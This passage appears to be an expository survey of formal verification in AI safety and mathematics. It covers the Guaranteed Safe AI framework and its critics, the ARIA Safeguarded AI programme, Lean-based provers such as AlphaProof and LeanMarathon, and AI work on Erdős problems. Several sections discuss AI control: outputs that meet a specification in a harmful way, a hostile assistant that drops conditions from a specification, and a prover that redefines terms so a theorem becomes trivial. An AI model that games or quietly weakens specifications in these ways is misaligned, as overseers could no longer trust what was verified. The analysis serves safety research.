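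- The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier supplies a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification in that model.

The specification corresponds to the target statement and the verifier to the kernel. The world model is closest to a theorem's hypotheses and definitions, except that it is supposed to describe something outside mathematics.

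The proposal permits several ways of producing each part, with different roles for people.

| Part | Who writes it | What people approve |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Engineers, where the setting is simple or controlled; otherwise largely AI | In stronger versions, domain experts audit the whole model; in weaker ones, they test it against known scientific models |
| Safety specification | People, or AI assembling it from smaller parts | People audit every part, and ideally the public deliberates about how much risk is acceptable |
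| Verifier | People write the checker and AI supplies the proofs | People need to trust the checker but need not read the proofs |

The authors rank the options by how much safety each would provide if it worked. They place a specification that AI assembled from human-audited parts above one that people wrote by hand for a few limited properties, presumably because the AI-assembled one can cover more. So they require people to read and approve the statement, but not to write it themselves, as Tao's contributors mostly did.

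Some of their examples are much closer to mathematics than others. In one, an AI translates code from C to Rust. The specification is that the new program does the same thing as the old one and has none of the security flaws on a given list. The world model consists of the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. Experts could write most of that down today. In another, a household robot must do chores while "ensuring no harm comes to humans", and in a third, a medical system must diagnose diseases precisely. Someone would still have to turn these English goals into formal statements. The authors acknowledge that harm has no easy definition and that people disagree about borderline cases.

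They also argue that formal specifications make democratic oversight easier. A regulator who sees only test results has to trust that the tests covered what matters, but anyone can challenge a written specification and its assumptions. Parties that distrust each other could check the same certificate, much as states verify compliance with nuclear treaties. This seems right, though a specification for a complex system could be so long and technical that few outsiders could challenge it.

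### No kernel checks the model

A proof in this framework shows that the AI's output is acceptable if the world behaves like the model. Whether the world does so is an empirical question. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate how much errors in the model can weaken the guarantee. If people have proved that a plan meets its specification for n steps, and they believe the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, they should expect the plan to meet the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

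If n is 1,000, that comes to 99.9% when ε is one in a million, but only about 37% when ε is one in a thousand. The proof is equally valid in both cases. Someone has to estimate ε from observation, and a kernel can't check whether the estimate is accurate.

Verified software has already run into this problem. The same authors note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proofs could be flawless and still not apply, because they described the programs but not the physics of the chips.

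Critics go further and doubt that anyone can build a good enough model of a complicated setting. The paper offers three replies. A model can include its own uncertainty. An AI that could reliably carry out dangerous, complicated plans would show that accurate models are possible. And every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

The first and third replies are reasonable, but the second proves less than the argument requires. A capable AI may have an accurate model that people can't read and so can't audit. The paper concedes that a highly accurate model of human behavior would amount to a general AI, and that making such a model interpretable may be impossible. It suggests listing everything a person might plausibly do and requiring the plan to be safe in every case.

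Nora Ammann, a coauthor, develops that idea in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). A model can be true without being precise. For example, it might consist only of the claim that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. If that claim is correct, it can support a guarantee about anything that depends on the temperature staying below 50. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation because it covers everything that can happen and probably some things that can't.

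The model may cover so much that the guarantee becomes useless. If a self-driving car must be safe for anything a pedestrian could physically do, it may have to stay parked. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the original paper was drafted, wrote in reply to Ammann that it was "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations were feasible. He liked her plan to monitor systems while they run and switch to a backup when reality departs from the model, but argued that nobody would need this if they believed the guarantee. That overstates the conflict, because a guarantee relative to a model is still worth having if someone watches for the model's failures. But the need for monitoring does make "guaranteed safe" a misleading name, as another commenter complained.

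Screening synthetic DNA illustrates the disagreement. A critic claimed that predicting a virus's virulence would require simulating an entire human body. Ammann answers that it's enough to compare each protein the virus makes with each protein on the surface of human cells, because the virus can't infect anyone if no pairing lets it into a cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which she considers acceptable. The computation is much more manageable, but it still depends on biologists being right about how proteins interact and how viruses enter cells.

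Steve Omohundro, another coauthor, proposes something simpler in the same discussion. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the machine would have to prove only that it makes sequences on that list and nothing else. That statement is short enough for a person to read and check because the board has already done the biology. The proof does not cover the board's judgment.

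### Meeting a specification in an unwanted way

Even with a perfect model, two plans that meet the same specification can have very different effects, and people have to live with the one the AI chose. This problem hardly exists in pure mathematics, where any valid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem will do for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

Suppose the operator of a power grid asks for a controller that never lets a line carry more than its rated load. A controller that cuts off a town whenever demand rises would meet that specification. The operator can add that every customer must have power, but then no controller can meet the specification during a shortage, and someone has to decide who loses power first. These changes to the specification are choices about what people want, and nobody can derive them from a model of the grid.

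An AI that searches hard for a solution is particularly likely to find gaps like this. Dalrymple and colleagues relate the problem to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A proxy for harm may track real harm well in ordinary situations but stop tracking it under strong optimization. They conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate, especially for a capable system. Unfaithful statements in mathematics have the same weakness, but they usually lead only to a worthless theorem, while an unfaithful safety specification lets a harmful action pass verification.

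Ammann has several answers:

- Her approach doesn't need a complete account of human values. It often needs only a cautious list of states that a system must avoid, with a separate description of the goal it should reach.
- Sometimes the proof can establish only that a simple backup controller could still bring the system to safety.
- Narrow AI tools can look for surprising consequences of a draft specification and show them to its authors before anyone relies on it.
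- Most other approaches to AI safety also leave a gap between what people specify and what they intend, and fewer of them put the specification where outsiders can inspect it.

The tools that look for surprises are probably the most useful of these, since Tao's group used AI in much the same way to find false statements, but they help only with the mistakes they find. The cautious list works best where engineers already know which states are dangerous.

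She also proposes a more radical answer, requiring a proof that the solution is unique as well as correct. If only one output meets the specification, the AI can only supply it or decline, so its influence is again limited to a single bit, as with the provability oracle. Where uniqueness is too hard to prove, people could instead limit how many acceptable solutions the AI can choose from. But few practical tasks have exactly one good answer. A commenter asked her what share of economically valuable work would qualify, and the discussion contains no estimate.

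Some criticisms are weaker. Critics read the proposal as promising a failure rate of zero, but Martinez Suñe replied that a specification can include probabilities of harm. Hatfield-Dodds argued in a talk that nobody can reason formally about the billions of numbers inside a large neural network. Ammann largely agrees, but says the guarantees concern a system's behavior in a formal world model, not the network's internals.

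The dispute about scope is harder to resolve. Ammann says the approach suits areas that people understand scientifically, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. She also says it is meant for AI so capable that it might manipulate anyone who talks to it. Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates use closed, well-understood settings to argue that the approach is feasible and the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could add up to broad coverage, and that secure infrastructure would limit the damage a hostile AI could do. That is a good case for doing the work, but it leaves people without a specification for the most general systems, the ones that worried them in the first place.

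### The ARIA programme in 2026

Hatfield-Dodds also called the approach vaporware and asked for a demonstration. The largest attempt at one in these sources is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the position paper's lead author. He set out to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers" that check its outputs.

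ARIA has since changed the plan twice. In November 2025 it dropped an £18 million effort to train specialized AI for the programme and put the money into tools for modeling and proof. Dalrymple said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon without the programme's help. In 2026 ARIA cancelled a planned round of projects in physical industries and moved the programme's main focus to cybersecurity. A gatekeeper does little good if people can use the same AI without one, and according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the pace of AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

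Ammann took over as director, and her revised thesis of May 2026 drops the original political goal. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. ARIA is putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

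ARIA gave up the broader test before running it, so none of this shows that the original idea was wrong. But the programme has moved toward software, where critics thought formal proof was most plausible. Software is already a formal object, so guarantees about it depend much less on a model of the physical world.

The case for trying this now is that AI lets people produce proofs with much less human work. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) reports that people spent about 27 person-years verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system. On a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, off-the-shelf models produced verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in a second and 27% in a third. The benchmark supplied the specifications, but for real systems, Ammann writes, getting the specification and its assumptions right "remains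 genuinely hard."

In her thesis, people therefore have a job much like the one Tao gave mathematicians. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI does more of the proving, so the programme is building tools that help people write and audit them. It also funds work on who should choose acceptable levels of risk and how to combine the preferences of people who disagree. The aim is to let a small team direct and audit a much larger group of AI agents, but the thesis lists these as problems still to be solved.

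AI would also help with the specifications. In 2025 Ammann warned against fully automating the world model, because that would expose people to an AI's mistakes or to deliberate deception. She wanted narrow AI assistants to make suggestions and human experts to keep the result readable. The 2026 thesis describes people and AI developing models and specifications together, and says that how much the programme can gain from AI still depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is.

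That concession is significant because the kernel checks only the proof. Even a hostile prover can't get a false theorem accepted, but an assistant that drafts the specification can leave out a condition that its human readers never think to ask for, and the kernel will still accept a valid proof of the incomplete specification.

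## AlphaProof and its successors: provers that choose their own lemmas

In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that two of its AI systems had together reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for school students. One of them, AlphaProof, worked much like the provability oracle. People wrote a theorem in Lean, the machine searched for a proof, and Lean checked it. With later provers, people mostly still state the theorem, but the machines also write long plans full of intermediate statements that no person asked for.

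### AlphaProof at the 2024 Olympiad

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how the team entered the competition. They stopped training AlphaProof before the organizers released the six problems. Experts then translated five of them into Lean by hand. The other, a geometry problem, went to a separate system called AlphaGeometry 2 because Mathlib lacked much of the vocabulary needed to state such problems.

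The team had asked the judges about this arrangement in advance, and they cared mainly about whether the system could solve formally stated problems, not whether it could translate them. Translation was sometimes hard even for the experts, who failed to formalize one of the combinatorics problems on the first day. As a side experiment, the team ran its autoformalizer, which correctly stated three of the five problems, the same three that AlphaProof went on to prove. The autoformalizer could have supplied those three statements, but someone would still have had to identify which of its statements were correct. On a test set of 50 typical IMO problems, it succeeded on 60% overall and only 33% in combinatorics.

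A machine also filled in part of the human-written statements. Four of the five problems asked for an answer as well as a proof (for example, "find all functions such that..."), and the experts left a `sorry` placeholder where the answer belonged. Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each one. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6.

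When a problem leaves the answer open, a prover can give one that is correct but useless, such as "all functions that satisfy the condition." The documentation for comparator warns about this kind of trick. Here two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, judged the finished proofs under the official rules and gave each full marks.

AlphaProof solved problems 1, 2 and 6 but neither of the combinatorics problems. Only five contestants solved problem 6, the hardest that year. Each proof took two to three days of computation, far more time than contestants get. With the geometry solution, the total was 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

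### How AlphaProof searches and trains

From the known facts and remaining goals at each point in a Lean proof, AlphaProof's neural network suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A search program tries the suggestions in Lean and concentrates on the promising ones. The method comes from AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for playing chess and Go.

Some tactics split a goal into several smaller ones that all need proofs, so AlphaProof was already choosing intermediate goals, one step at a time. The designers influenced which splits it preferred through the scoring, which subtracts one point for each tactic but counts only the longest branch after a split. Two branches of 10 steps therefore score better than branches of 2 and 15 steps, even though the second proof is shorter overall. According to Hubert and colleagues, this encourages the system to split goals into parts of similar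 difficulty.

The network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 proof steps that people had written for Mathlib. After that, AlphaProof learned from its own successful attempts. This required far more problems than people had ever formalized, so the autoformalizer turned about a million natural-language problems into roughly 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each. Many of these were presumably unfaithful, but this did little harm because an unfaithful translation is still a definite claim that AlphaProof can practice proving or refuting.

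Software also selected AlphaProof's practice problems. It prioritized new problems and those AlphaProof solved only some of the time over those AlphaProof had mastered or kept failing. This stage used about 80,000 chip-days of computing, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains again after seeing the target statement. Gemini writes variants of the target, guided by 791 example pairs of problems and variants. Some variants are simpler or more general versions of the problem, and others are possible lemmas or steps in a decomposition. A program adds more by systematically changing the hypotheses and conclusion. Promising variants are varied again, for up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of AlphaProof trains on all of them while still attempting the target.

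Suppose the target is that 6 divides n³ − n for every integer n. The variants might include "2 divides n³ − n", "6 divides n³ + 5n" and "30 divides n⁵ − n". They are meant to improve the network until it can prove the target, so they need not appear in the final proof or even be true.

This extra training raised AlphaProof's score on 258 past IMO problems from 43.7%, with up to 12 chip-hours of search per problem, to 58.3%, with 500 chip-days of additional training per problem. Hubert and colleagues caution that competition problems use a fixed stock of concepts, while research also requires building new ones. They consider it an open question how to give AI a sense of which mathematics is interesting.

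### Decomposition, step by step

Many later provers write a plan before they try to prove the target. For the n³ − n example, the target statement might look like this, where ℤ is the type of integers and ∣ means "divides":

```
theorem six_dvd (n : ℤ) : 6 ∣ n ^ 3 - n
```

A typical prover then works as follows:

1. It writes an informal proof. Here n³ − n equals (n − 1)n(n + 1), a product of three consecutive integers. At least one of them is even and one is a multiple of 3, so both 2 and 3 divide the product. Since 2 and 3 have no common factor, 6 divides it too.
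2. It turns the proof into a Lean sketch, with a `sorry` in place of each difficult part:

```
theorem six_dvd (n : ℤ) : 6 ∣ n ^ 3 - n := by
  have h2 : 2 ∣ n ^ 3 - n := sorry
  have h3 : 3 ∣ n ^ 3 - n := sorry
  omega
```

3. Lean checks that the sketch holds together. The word `have` introduces an intermediate statement, and `omega` is a tactic for integer arithmetic that derives the target from h2 and h3.
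4. The prover treats each intermediate statement as a theorem of its own and tries to prove it, using earlier ones where they help.
5. If every attempt succeeds, it puts the proofs in place of the `sorry`s, and Lean checks the complete file.
6. If an intermediate statement is too hard, the prover decomposes it in the same way. If the statement looks false or badly worded, the prover goes back to step 2 and writes a new sketch.

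Tao's blueprints worked in much the same way, except that Tao wrote the plan and volunteers filled the gaps.

A sketch can pass step 3 even if it can't be completed. Suppose the prover had proposed a single lemma, that 12 divides n³ − n. The target follows immediately, because every multiple of 12 is a multiple of 6. But the lemma is false, since n = 2 gives 6. No valid proof can replace that `sorry`, so the prover has to start again with another sketch.

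### What each prover added

Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, used a large general-purpose model to write proof sketches and a much smaller one to fill the gaps. When the small model could not prove a theorem directly but could prove every lemma in the sketch, the team joined the lemma proofs into a complete proof. They trained a new model on these complete proofs so that it learned to plan as well as prove. They also used the lemmas as training problems.

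During training, the new model's proofs often departed from the lemmas in its own plan, so the team penalized the mismatch in the early stages. The penalty made the proofs more accurate, especially for difficult theorems. The mismatch is a reason not to assume that an AI's written plan describes the proof it submits.

Seed-Prover, from the Chinese company ByteDance, stores each lemma separately so that it can reuse it in later attempts. In the setting that uses the most computation, it first explores the problem without committing to a plan, proposing about 5,000 conjectures and trying to prove or disprove each one (*Seed-Prover*, 2025). If the problem concerns an unknown function, for example, it might conjecture that the function is periodic or never takes the same value twice. After days of work, it has proved several thousand facts. It discards those that seem irrelevant or have short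 proofs, and uses a few hundred of the rest to try to solve the original problem. The conjectures serve a problem that people supplied, unlike those of systems trained to invent conjectures for their own sake.

*Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at the University of California, San Diego, and Apple, breaks lemmas down repeatedly, up to five levels deep. A specialized prover attempts each lemma four times before a larger model checks whether the lemma is true. The prover goes first because it is cheaper to run and a valid proof shows that the lemma is true. If the attempts fail, the larger model looks for mistakes in the lemma, such as a missing hypothesis. Another common mistake comes from Lean's natural numbers, for which subtraction stops at zero. The lemma (n − 1) + 1 = n looks obvious but fails at n = 0, where Lean evaluates the left side as 1.

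The system's performance depended heavily on the planning model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the planner, it solved 462 of the 660 problems in PutnamBench, a set of formal statements from the Putnam university mathematics competition. With the weaker gpt-oss-120b and the same specialized prover, it solved only 88, about the same rate as the prover achieved alone. The planner also writes some of the shorter proofs, so better lemmas may not account for the whole difference.

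In Harmonic's Aristotle, a language model writes an informal proof and rewrites it as a series of lemmas with very short proofs. The model then translates the lemmas into Lean and corrects them using Lean's error messages. A search program tries to prove the lemmas before it attempts the target theorem. *Aristotle* (2025) calls the process noisy. The informal proofs usually have gaps, and some lemma statements are still wrong after correction, but enough are right that the system does better than search alone.

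Results on PutnamBench improved quickly. Ren and colleagues reported solving 49 of 658 problems in April 2025, *Seed-Prover* 331 of 657 in July, and *Hilbert* 462 of 660 in September, on slightly different versions of the benchmark. ByteDance's next version, *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), checks one lemma at a time and caches each success, so it never has to prove the same lemma twice.

By January 2026, the newest Putnam exam could no longer separate the best systems, because two of them had solved every problem. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared four provers on the 12 problems of the 2025 exam. Aristotle solved 10, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11, and both Axiom Math's AxiomProver and the paper's own system solved all 12. The paper's system gave Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, tools for working with Lean and searching its libraries, and used no specially trained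 prover.

Here too, much of the gain came from planning. The agent solved four problems on its own, and 11 when another model could write informal proofs for it. It solved the last one only after the researchers isolated the central lemma and gave it to a separate agent. That problem took 34 hours and a budget of about $1,000, while most of the others had budgets of about $50.

### Longer projects and LeanMarathon

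Formalizing a research paper can require hundreds of lemmas, and a prover can fail in ways that hardly matter on an exam problem. In *LeanMarathon*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report that a system may drift into proving correct results that no longer lead to the target, or get lost among ever more subproblems. Repairs can also cause trouble, because changing a definition may break proofs far away.

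Their system divides the work among four kinds of AI agent:

- The Blueprinter reads the paper and writes a plan in Lean, with placeholders instead of proofs.
- The Target-Reviewer checks whether each target statement in the plan matches the theorem that people asked for. It cannot edit anything.
- Each Worker proves one lemma, and may change only that lemma's part of the file.
- The Refiner repairs problems that affect several lemmas at once.

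The first plan will probably need revision, so the agents may split a lemma that is too large or correct one that is wrong. The system proves lemmas whose dependencies are already complete. The Blueprinter aims for a plan in which correcting a wrong statement requires changing as few others as possible. This is a sensible engineering goal, but it differs from choosing the lemmas that best explain the argument to a reader.

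The team tested *LeanMarathon* on two papers covering four problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In three runs without human help, it formalized all seven target theorems and proved 258 lemmas and theorems along the way. Aristotle, which the team ran for comparison, failed on both papers after tens of hours. The test was small, and both papers already contained the proofs, but their theorems are much closer to research than exam problems are.

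The six decisions fell as follows:

| Decision | AlphaProof at the 2024 IMO | Exam provers of 2025 | LeanMarathon, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | The competition's problem setters | Competition problem setters | Researchers, who chose two papers and their main theorems |
| Writing its formal statement | Experts, with answers from Gemini where needed | Mostly people | An AI agent, from theorems that people specified; another agent reviewed it |
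| Choosing intermediate statements | The search program, one tactic at a time | Language models | AI agents, which could revise the plan |
| Ordering the work | The search program | Language models and search procedures that people designed | Software that follows the dependency graph |
| Proving | AlphaProof | AI provers | Worker agents |
| Accepting the result | Lean, an axiom check and two human judges | Lean | Lean and automatic checks, after the agent review of the targets |

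### Why a bad lemma cannot spoil an accepted theorem

These provers choose far more statements than people do, and some of the statements are wrong, but people can trust the final theorem without reading the lemmas.

Call the target T and the lemmas L₁ to Lₖ. A complete proof has to establish every lemma it uses and show that those lemmas imply T. The kernel checks all of this. A lemma can therefore go wrong in only a few ways:

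- If the lemma is false, the prover cannot prove it, so a proof of T that relies on it will never be complete.
- If it is true but irrelevant, the proof of T does not need it. The prover has wasted some effort.
- If it is true but says something other than what the prover intended, either it still helps to prove T or Lean rejects the step that uses it. A prover might state h2 only for even n, for instance. That version is easy to prove, but it is not enough to establish the target for every n.

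In each case, any theorem Lean accepts is still the one people wrote. The lemmas don't have to be faithful to anything or come from a trustworthy source, so *Aristotle* can tolerate errors in its lemma statements, and *Seed-Prover* can propose thousands of conjectures without anyone checking them first.

The argument requires the proof to be complete. In Tao's number theory network, a false statement could support other results because contributors had deliberately left it unproved. AlphaProof also uses placeholders for unfinished goals during its search, so its developers recheck every finished proof with ordinary Lean and confirm that it uses only the three standard axioms. The kernel must also be sound, as with any other proof.

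The argument also doesn't protect against mistakes in T itself. Hubert and colleagues had to correct some statements in miniF2F, a widely used set of competition problems, because they were false or had contradictory hypotheses. They also found mistranslated problems in PutnamBench. A prover's solution to such a problem can be valid, but its score is then a weaker measure of mathematical ability than it appears.

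### What the choice of lemmas still decides

Even a harmless lemma can take a lot of computation. In the *Hilbert* tests, the hardest high school competition problems took more than 20 million tokens each. Much of the procedure is for finding and replacing lemmas that are false, badly stated or too difficult. A person who controls only the target theorem can set a budget but has little other say over how the prover uses it.

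The choice of lemmas also affects how readable a proof is. For one problem on the 2025 Putnam exam, Aristotle's proof had 291 lines, while those from three other systems had 929, 1,310 and 2,499. Provers that build a proof tactic by tactic tend to produce shorter code, so the comparison does not isolate the choice of lemmas. Still, a reader trying to understand the solution would find the four proofs very different, even though Lean accepts them all.

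A short proof may not teach much either. To prove that 6 divides n³ − n, a prover could check the six possible remainders when n is divided by 6. For n from 0 to 5, the expression equals 0, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120, all multiples of 6. This proof is complete, but it doesn't show the role of consecutive integers. The factorization into (n − 1)n(n + 1) does, and it suggests a more general theorem, that the product of any k consecutive integers is divisible by 1 × 2 × ... × k. Checking remainders is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the original claim is true, but a mathematician looking for the next theorem might learn much more from the factorization.

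The selection process in *Seed-Prover* creates a similar problem. It discards proved facts that look unrelated to the target, which makes sense for solving an exam problem. But some of those facts might interest a mathematician for reasons the ranking does not measure.

Lemmas can also shape later provers. Ren and colleagues trained their model on machine-written lemmas, and Varambally and colleagues hope to train better models on *Hilbert*'s proofs. If this continues, machines will increasingly choose the problems that other machines learn from. The kernel will still reject false proofs, but it has no effect on which kinds of mathematics the systems become good at.

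### When the prover can edit definitions

The argument stops working if a prover may change the meaning of the target. Suppose a project gives n³ − n a name and states the theorem using that name:

```
def gap (n : ℤ) : ℤ := n ^ 3 - n
theorem six_dvd_gap (n : ℤ) : 6 ∣ gap n
```

If the prover changes the definition so that `gap n` is always 0, the theorem becomes trivial, because 6 divides 0. The theorem line looks exactly as it did before, and Lean accepts the proof, whereas it would reject one that relied on a false lemma.

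Comparator catches such a change if people control the file with the original target and its definitions. This is easy for an exam problem, because Mathlib usually contains the necessary definitions. It is harder in long projects, where agents may have to write definitions that the main theorem needs, or may revise statements they judge to be wrong, as Liu and colleagues saw their agent do while formalizing a recent paper. *LeanMarathon*'s Target-Reviewer checks the target statements before large-scale proving begins, but it is itself an AI agent, and the kernel cannot check its judgment.

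## Open problems set by people: the Erdős list and First Proof

Unlike exam questions, open problems often lack known answers and carefully checked wording. Late in 2025, people began giving AI systems hundreds of open problems at a time, mostly from a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. People had posed every question in advance, so they nominally kept the first of the six decisions. But they sometimes worked out what a question meant only after a machine had answered it, and the machine's abilities largely determined which questions got answers.

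### The list and its Lean version

Erdős, who died in 1996, wrote more than 1,500 papers and posed hundreds of unsolved problems in them. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, started ErdosProblems.com to collect them. Each problem has a page with its status and a discussion thread. The site listed 1,217 problems in September 2026, 652 of them unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Some are central to whole subfields, while others never attracted much attention.

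On the Erdős problems site, "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that in October 2025 users of OpenAI's GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved, and partial results on ten more.

Formal Conjectures, maintained by Google DeepMind, is an open-source library of open problems stated in Lean. Volunteers have added many of the Erdős problems. One problem may have several entries, because contributors split it into parts or add stronger and weaker variants from the commentary on it. A prover can therefore settle one entry and still leave the problem open.

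Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-search agent over all 353 Erdős statements then in the library, and it resolved nine. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, traced the nine statements to seven problems and judged that the agent had unambiguously resolved only four of the problems. Two others are still open because the agent settled only some of the parts or a variant.

The answer to the remaining one, problem 741, depends on how someone translates the word "density" in its English statement. The density of a set of whole numbers is the value that the share of numbers up to N belonging to the set approaches as N grows. If that share keeps rising and falling without settling, mathematicians use upper density, the highest level it keeps returning to, and lower density, the lowest. The agent disproved the version of the problem that uses exact density and proved the version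 that uses upper density. The version that uses lower density remains open.

### Problem 124: an omitted condition

Problem 124 is about sums of numbers whose digits are all 0 or 1, with each number written in a different base. With bases 3, 4 and 7, for example, 26 is 13 + 5 + 8, where 13 is 111 in base 3, 5 is 11 in base 4, and 8 is 11 in base 7. The problem asks whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of this kind, with one term from each base, whenever the fractions 1/(d − 1) for the bases d add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7 they add up to exactly 1.

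In 1996, Erdős and three coauthors conjectured a harder version in which the last digit of each term must be 0, so the number 1 can't be used to fill small gaps. (They also considered requiring more of the low digits to be 0.) This version needs the bases to have no common factor. For example, the bases 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 pass the test on fractions, but if every term ends in 0, then every term is a multiple of 3 and no sum can equal 100. Erdős restated the problem in two later papers without this condition. Perhaps he meant to allow a last digit of 1, which makes the condition unnecessary, or perhaps he forgot the condition.

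If the last digit may be 1, the problem is easy. List the powers of all the bases in increasing order, starting with a 1 for each base, and suppose the next power on the list is N. For each base d, the powers already listed add up to at least (N − 1)/(d − 1), by the formula for a geometric series. Since the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, the listed powers of all the bases add up to at least N − 1. So if the earlier powers can make every number up to their total, adding N leaves no gap. Repeating the argument covers every whole number.

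In late November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave the entry in Formal Conjectures to Harmonic's prover Aristotle, which found a proof from the formal statement alone. Alexeev noticed that the entry's Lean code mistakenly required the fractions to add up to exactly 1, while the accompanying text said at least 1. Aristotle proved the corrected version as well. But both versions allowed a last digit of 1, and comparison with the 1996 paper showed that neither proof settled the harder conjecture. Bloom's site now treats the two as separate questions.

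Apart from the slip that Alexeev corrected, the Lean statement matched the website's version, which had some basis in what Erdős wrote. Nobody seems to have noticed how much the missing condition mattered until a machine produced a proof that was too easy. Tao's group found many of its false statements the same way.

### Problem 728: a question people settled afterward

Problem 728, on factorials, is to find how large k = a + b − n can be when a, b and n are whole numbers and a! × b! divides n! × k!. For example, if a = 5, b = 3 and n = 6, then k = 2, and 5! × 3! = 720 divides 6! × 2! = 1,440. The interesting sizes of k are around the logarithm of n, which grows very slowly.

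The website's original wording of the problem was vague. If a = n, for instance, then k = b and the two products are identical, so k can be arbitrarily large. Erdős almost certainly didn't intend that answer, but it was unclear from the wording what would exclude it.

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) gives a day-by-day account. On January 4, 2026, Kevin Barreto of the University of Cambridge announced a Lean proof by Aristotle, based on an informal argument from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. The proof settled one reading of the problem. People on the site's forum discussed what Erdős had meant and agreed to count the proof as a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could also handle the version the forum had identified as the real problem. It could, and by January 6 Aristotle had produced a second formal proof.

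The final theorem requires a and b to lie between εn and (1 − ε)n, for a fixed ε below one half, which rules out a = n. It establishes that, for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂, there are infinitely many examples in which k lies between C₁ log n and C₂ log n.

To prove it, set n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k. The condition then becomes that one binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose k things from m + k, divides another, the number of ways to choose m things from 2m. In the example above, m = 3 and k = 2, and 10 divides 20. By a classical theorem, the number of times a prime p divides the second coefficient equals the number of carries in adding m to itself in base p. The proof therefore requires an m that gives many carries in every relevant base and for which none of the next k numbers is divisible by an unusually high power of a prime. Counting the bad choices between a large number M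 and 2M shows that they can't fill the interval, so a good m exists.

Lean checked all of this, but people still had to judge how autonomous the AI had been, whether the result was new, and how significant it was. Some thought a human observation had guided the second proof, until Barreto explained that it hadn't. Tao vouched for the AI systems' autonomy. A forum member, KoishiChan, searched for an earlier solution and found none. Sothanaphan calls 728 the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by AI acting autonomously. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the problem as open but minor, and within reach of known methods. Carl Pomerance, whose earlier work the proof resembles, soon showed that extending his own argument gives a very similar result.

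Nobody could have written a faithful formal statement of problem 728 in December, because there was no agreed question. Forum members settled what the question was after seeing a proof of something else, and they refused to reinterpret the problem to fit that proof. This was a real form of control, but it took several knowledgeable people a few days of attention for one problem.

### The Gemini study: 700 problems and four new answers

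From December 2 to 9, 2025, Google DeepMind had already run Aletheia, its Gemini-based research agent, on all 700 problems that the site then marked as open. Aletheia writes ordinary mathematical prose, not Lean, and includes an AI verifier that filters its answers. Feng, Trinh and colleagues followed Tao's advice and reported how many answers remained after each stage of filtering in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026).

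| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers the AI verifier passed as possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct, but for a question Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 |
| Of those 13, already solved in the literature | 9 |
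| Of those 13, apparently new | 4 |

Two of the four new answers are complete solutions, and the other two each solve one part of a problem. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that dividing 13 by 700 does not give a success rate. The 13 include answers that the AI found in published papers, and nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

Nearly four-fifths of the technically correct answers did not answer the intended question. Usually a term had two valid meanings, and the team had not given Aletheia the definitions that Bloom's site uses. In other cases the website or Erdős had left something out. Aletheia correctly solved problem 75 as written, which was nontrivial, and the website had copied the problem accurately from one of Erdős's papers. Outside experts then told the team that Erdős's wording was flawed. The team notes that formal verification would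 not have helped here.

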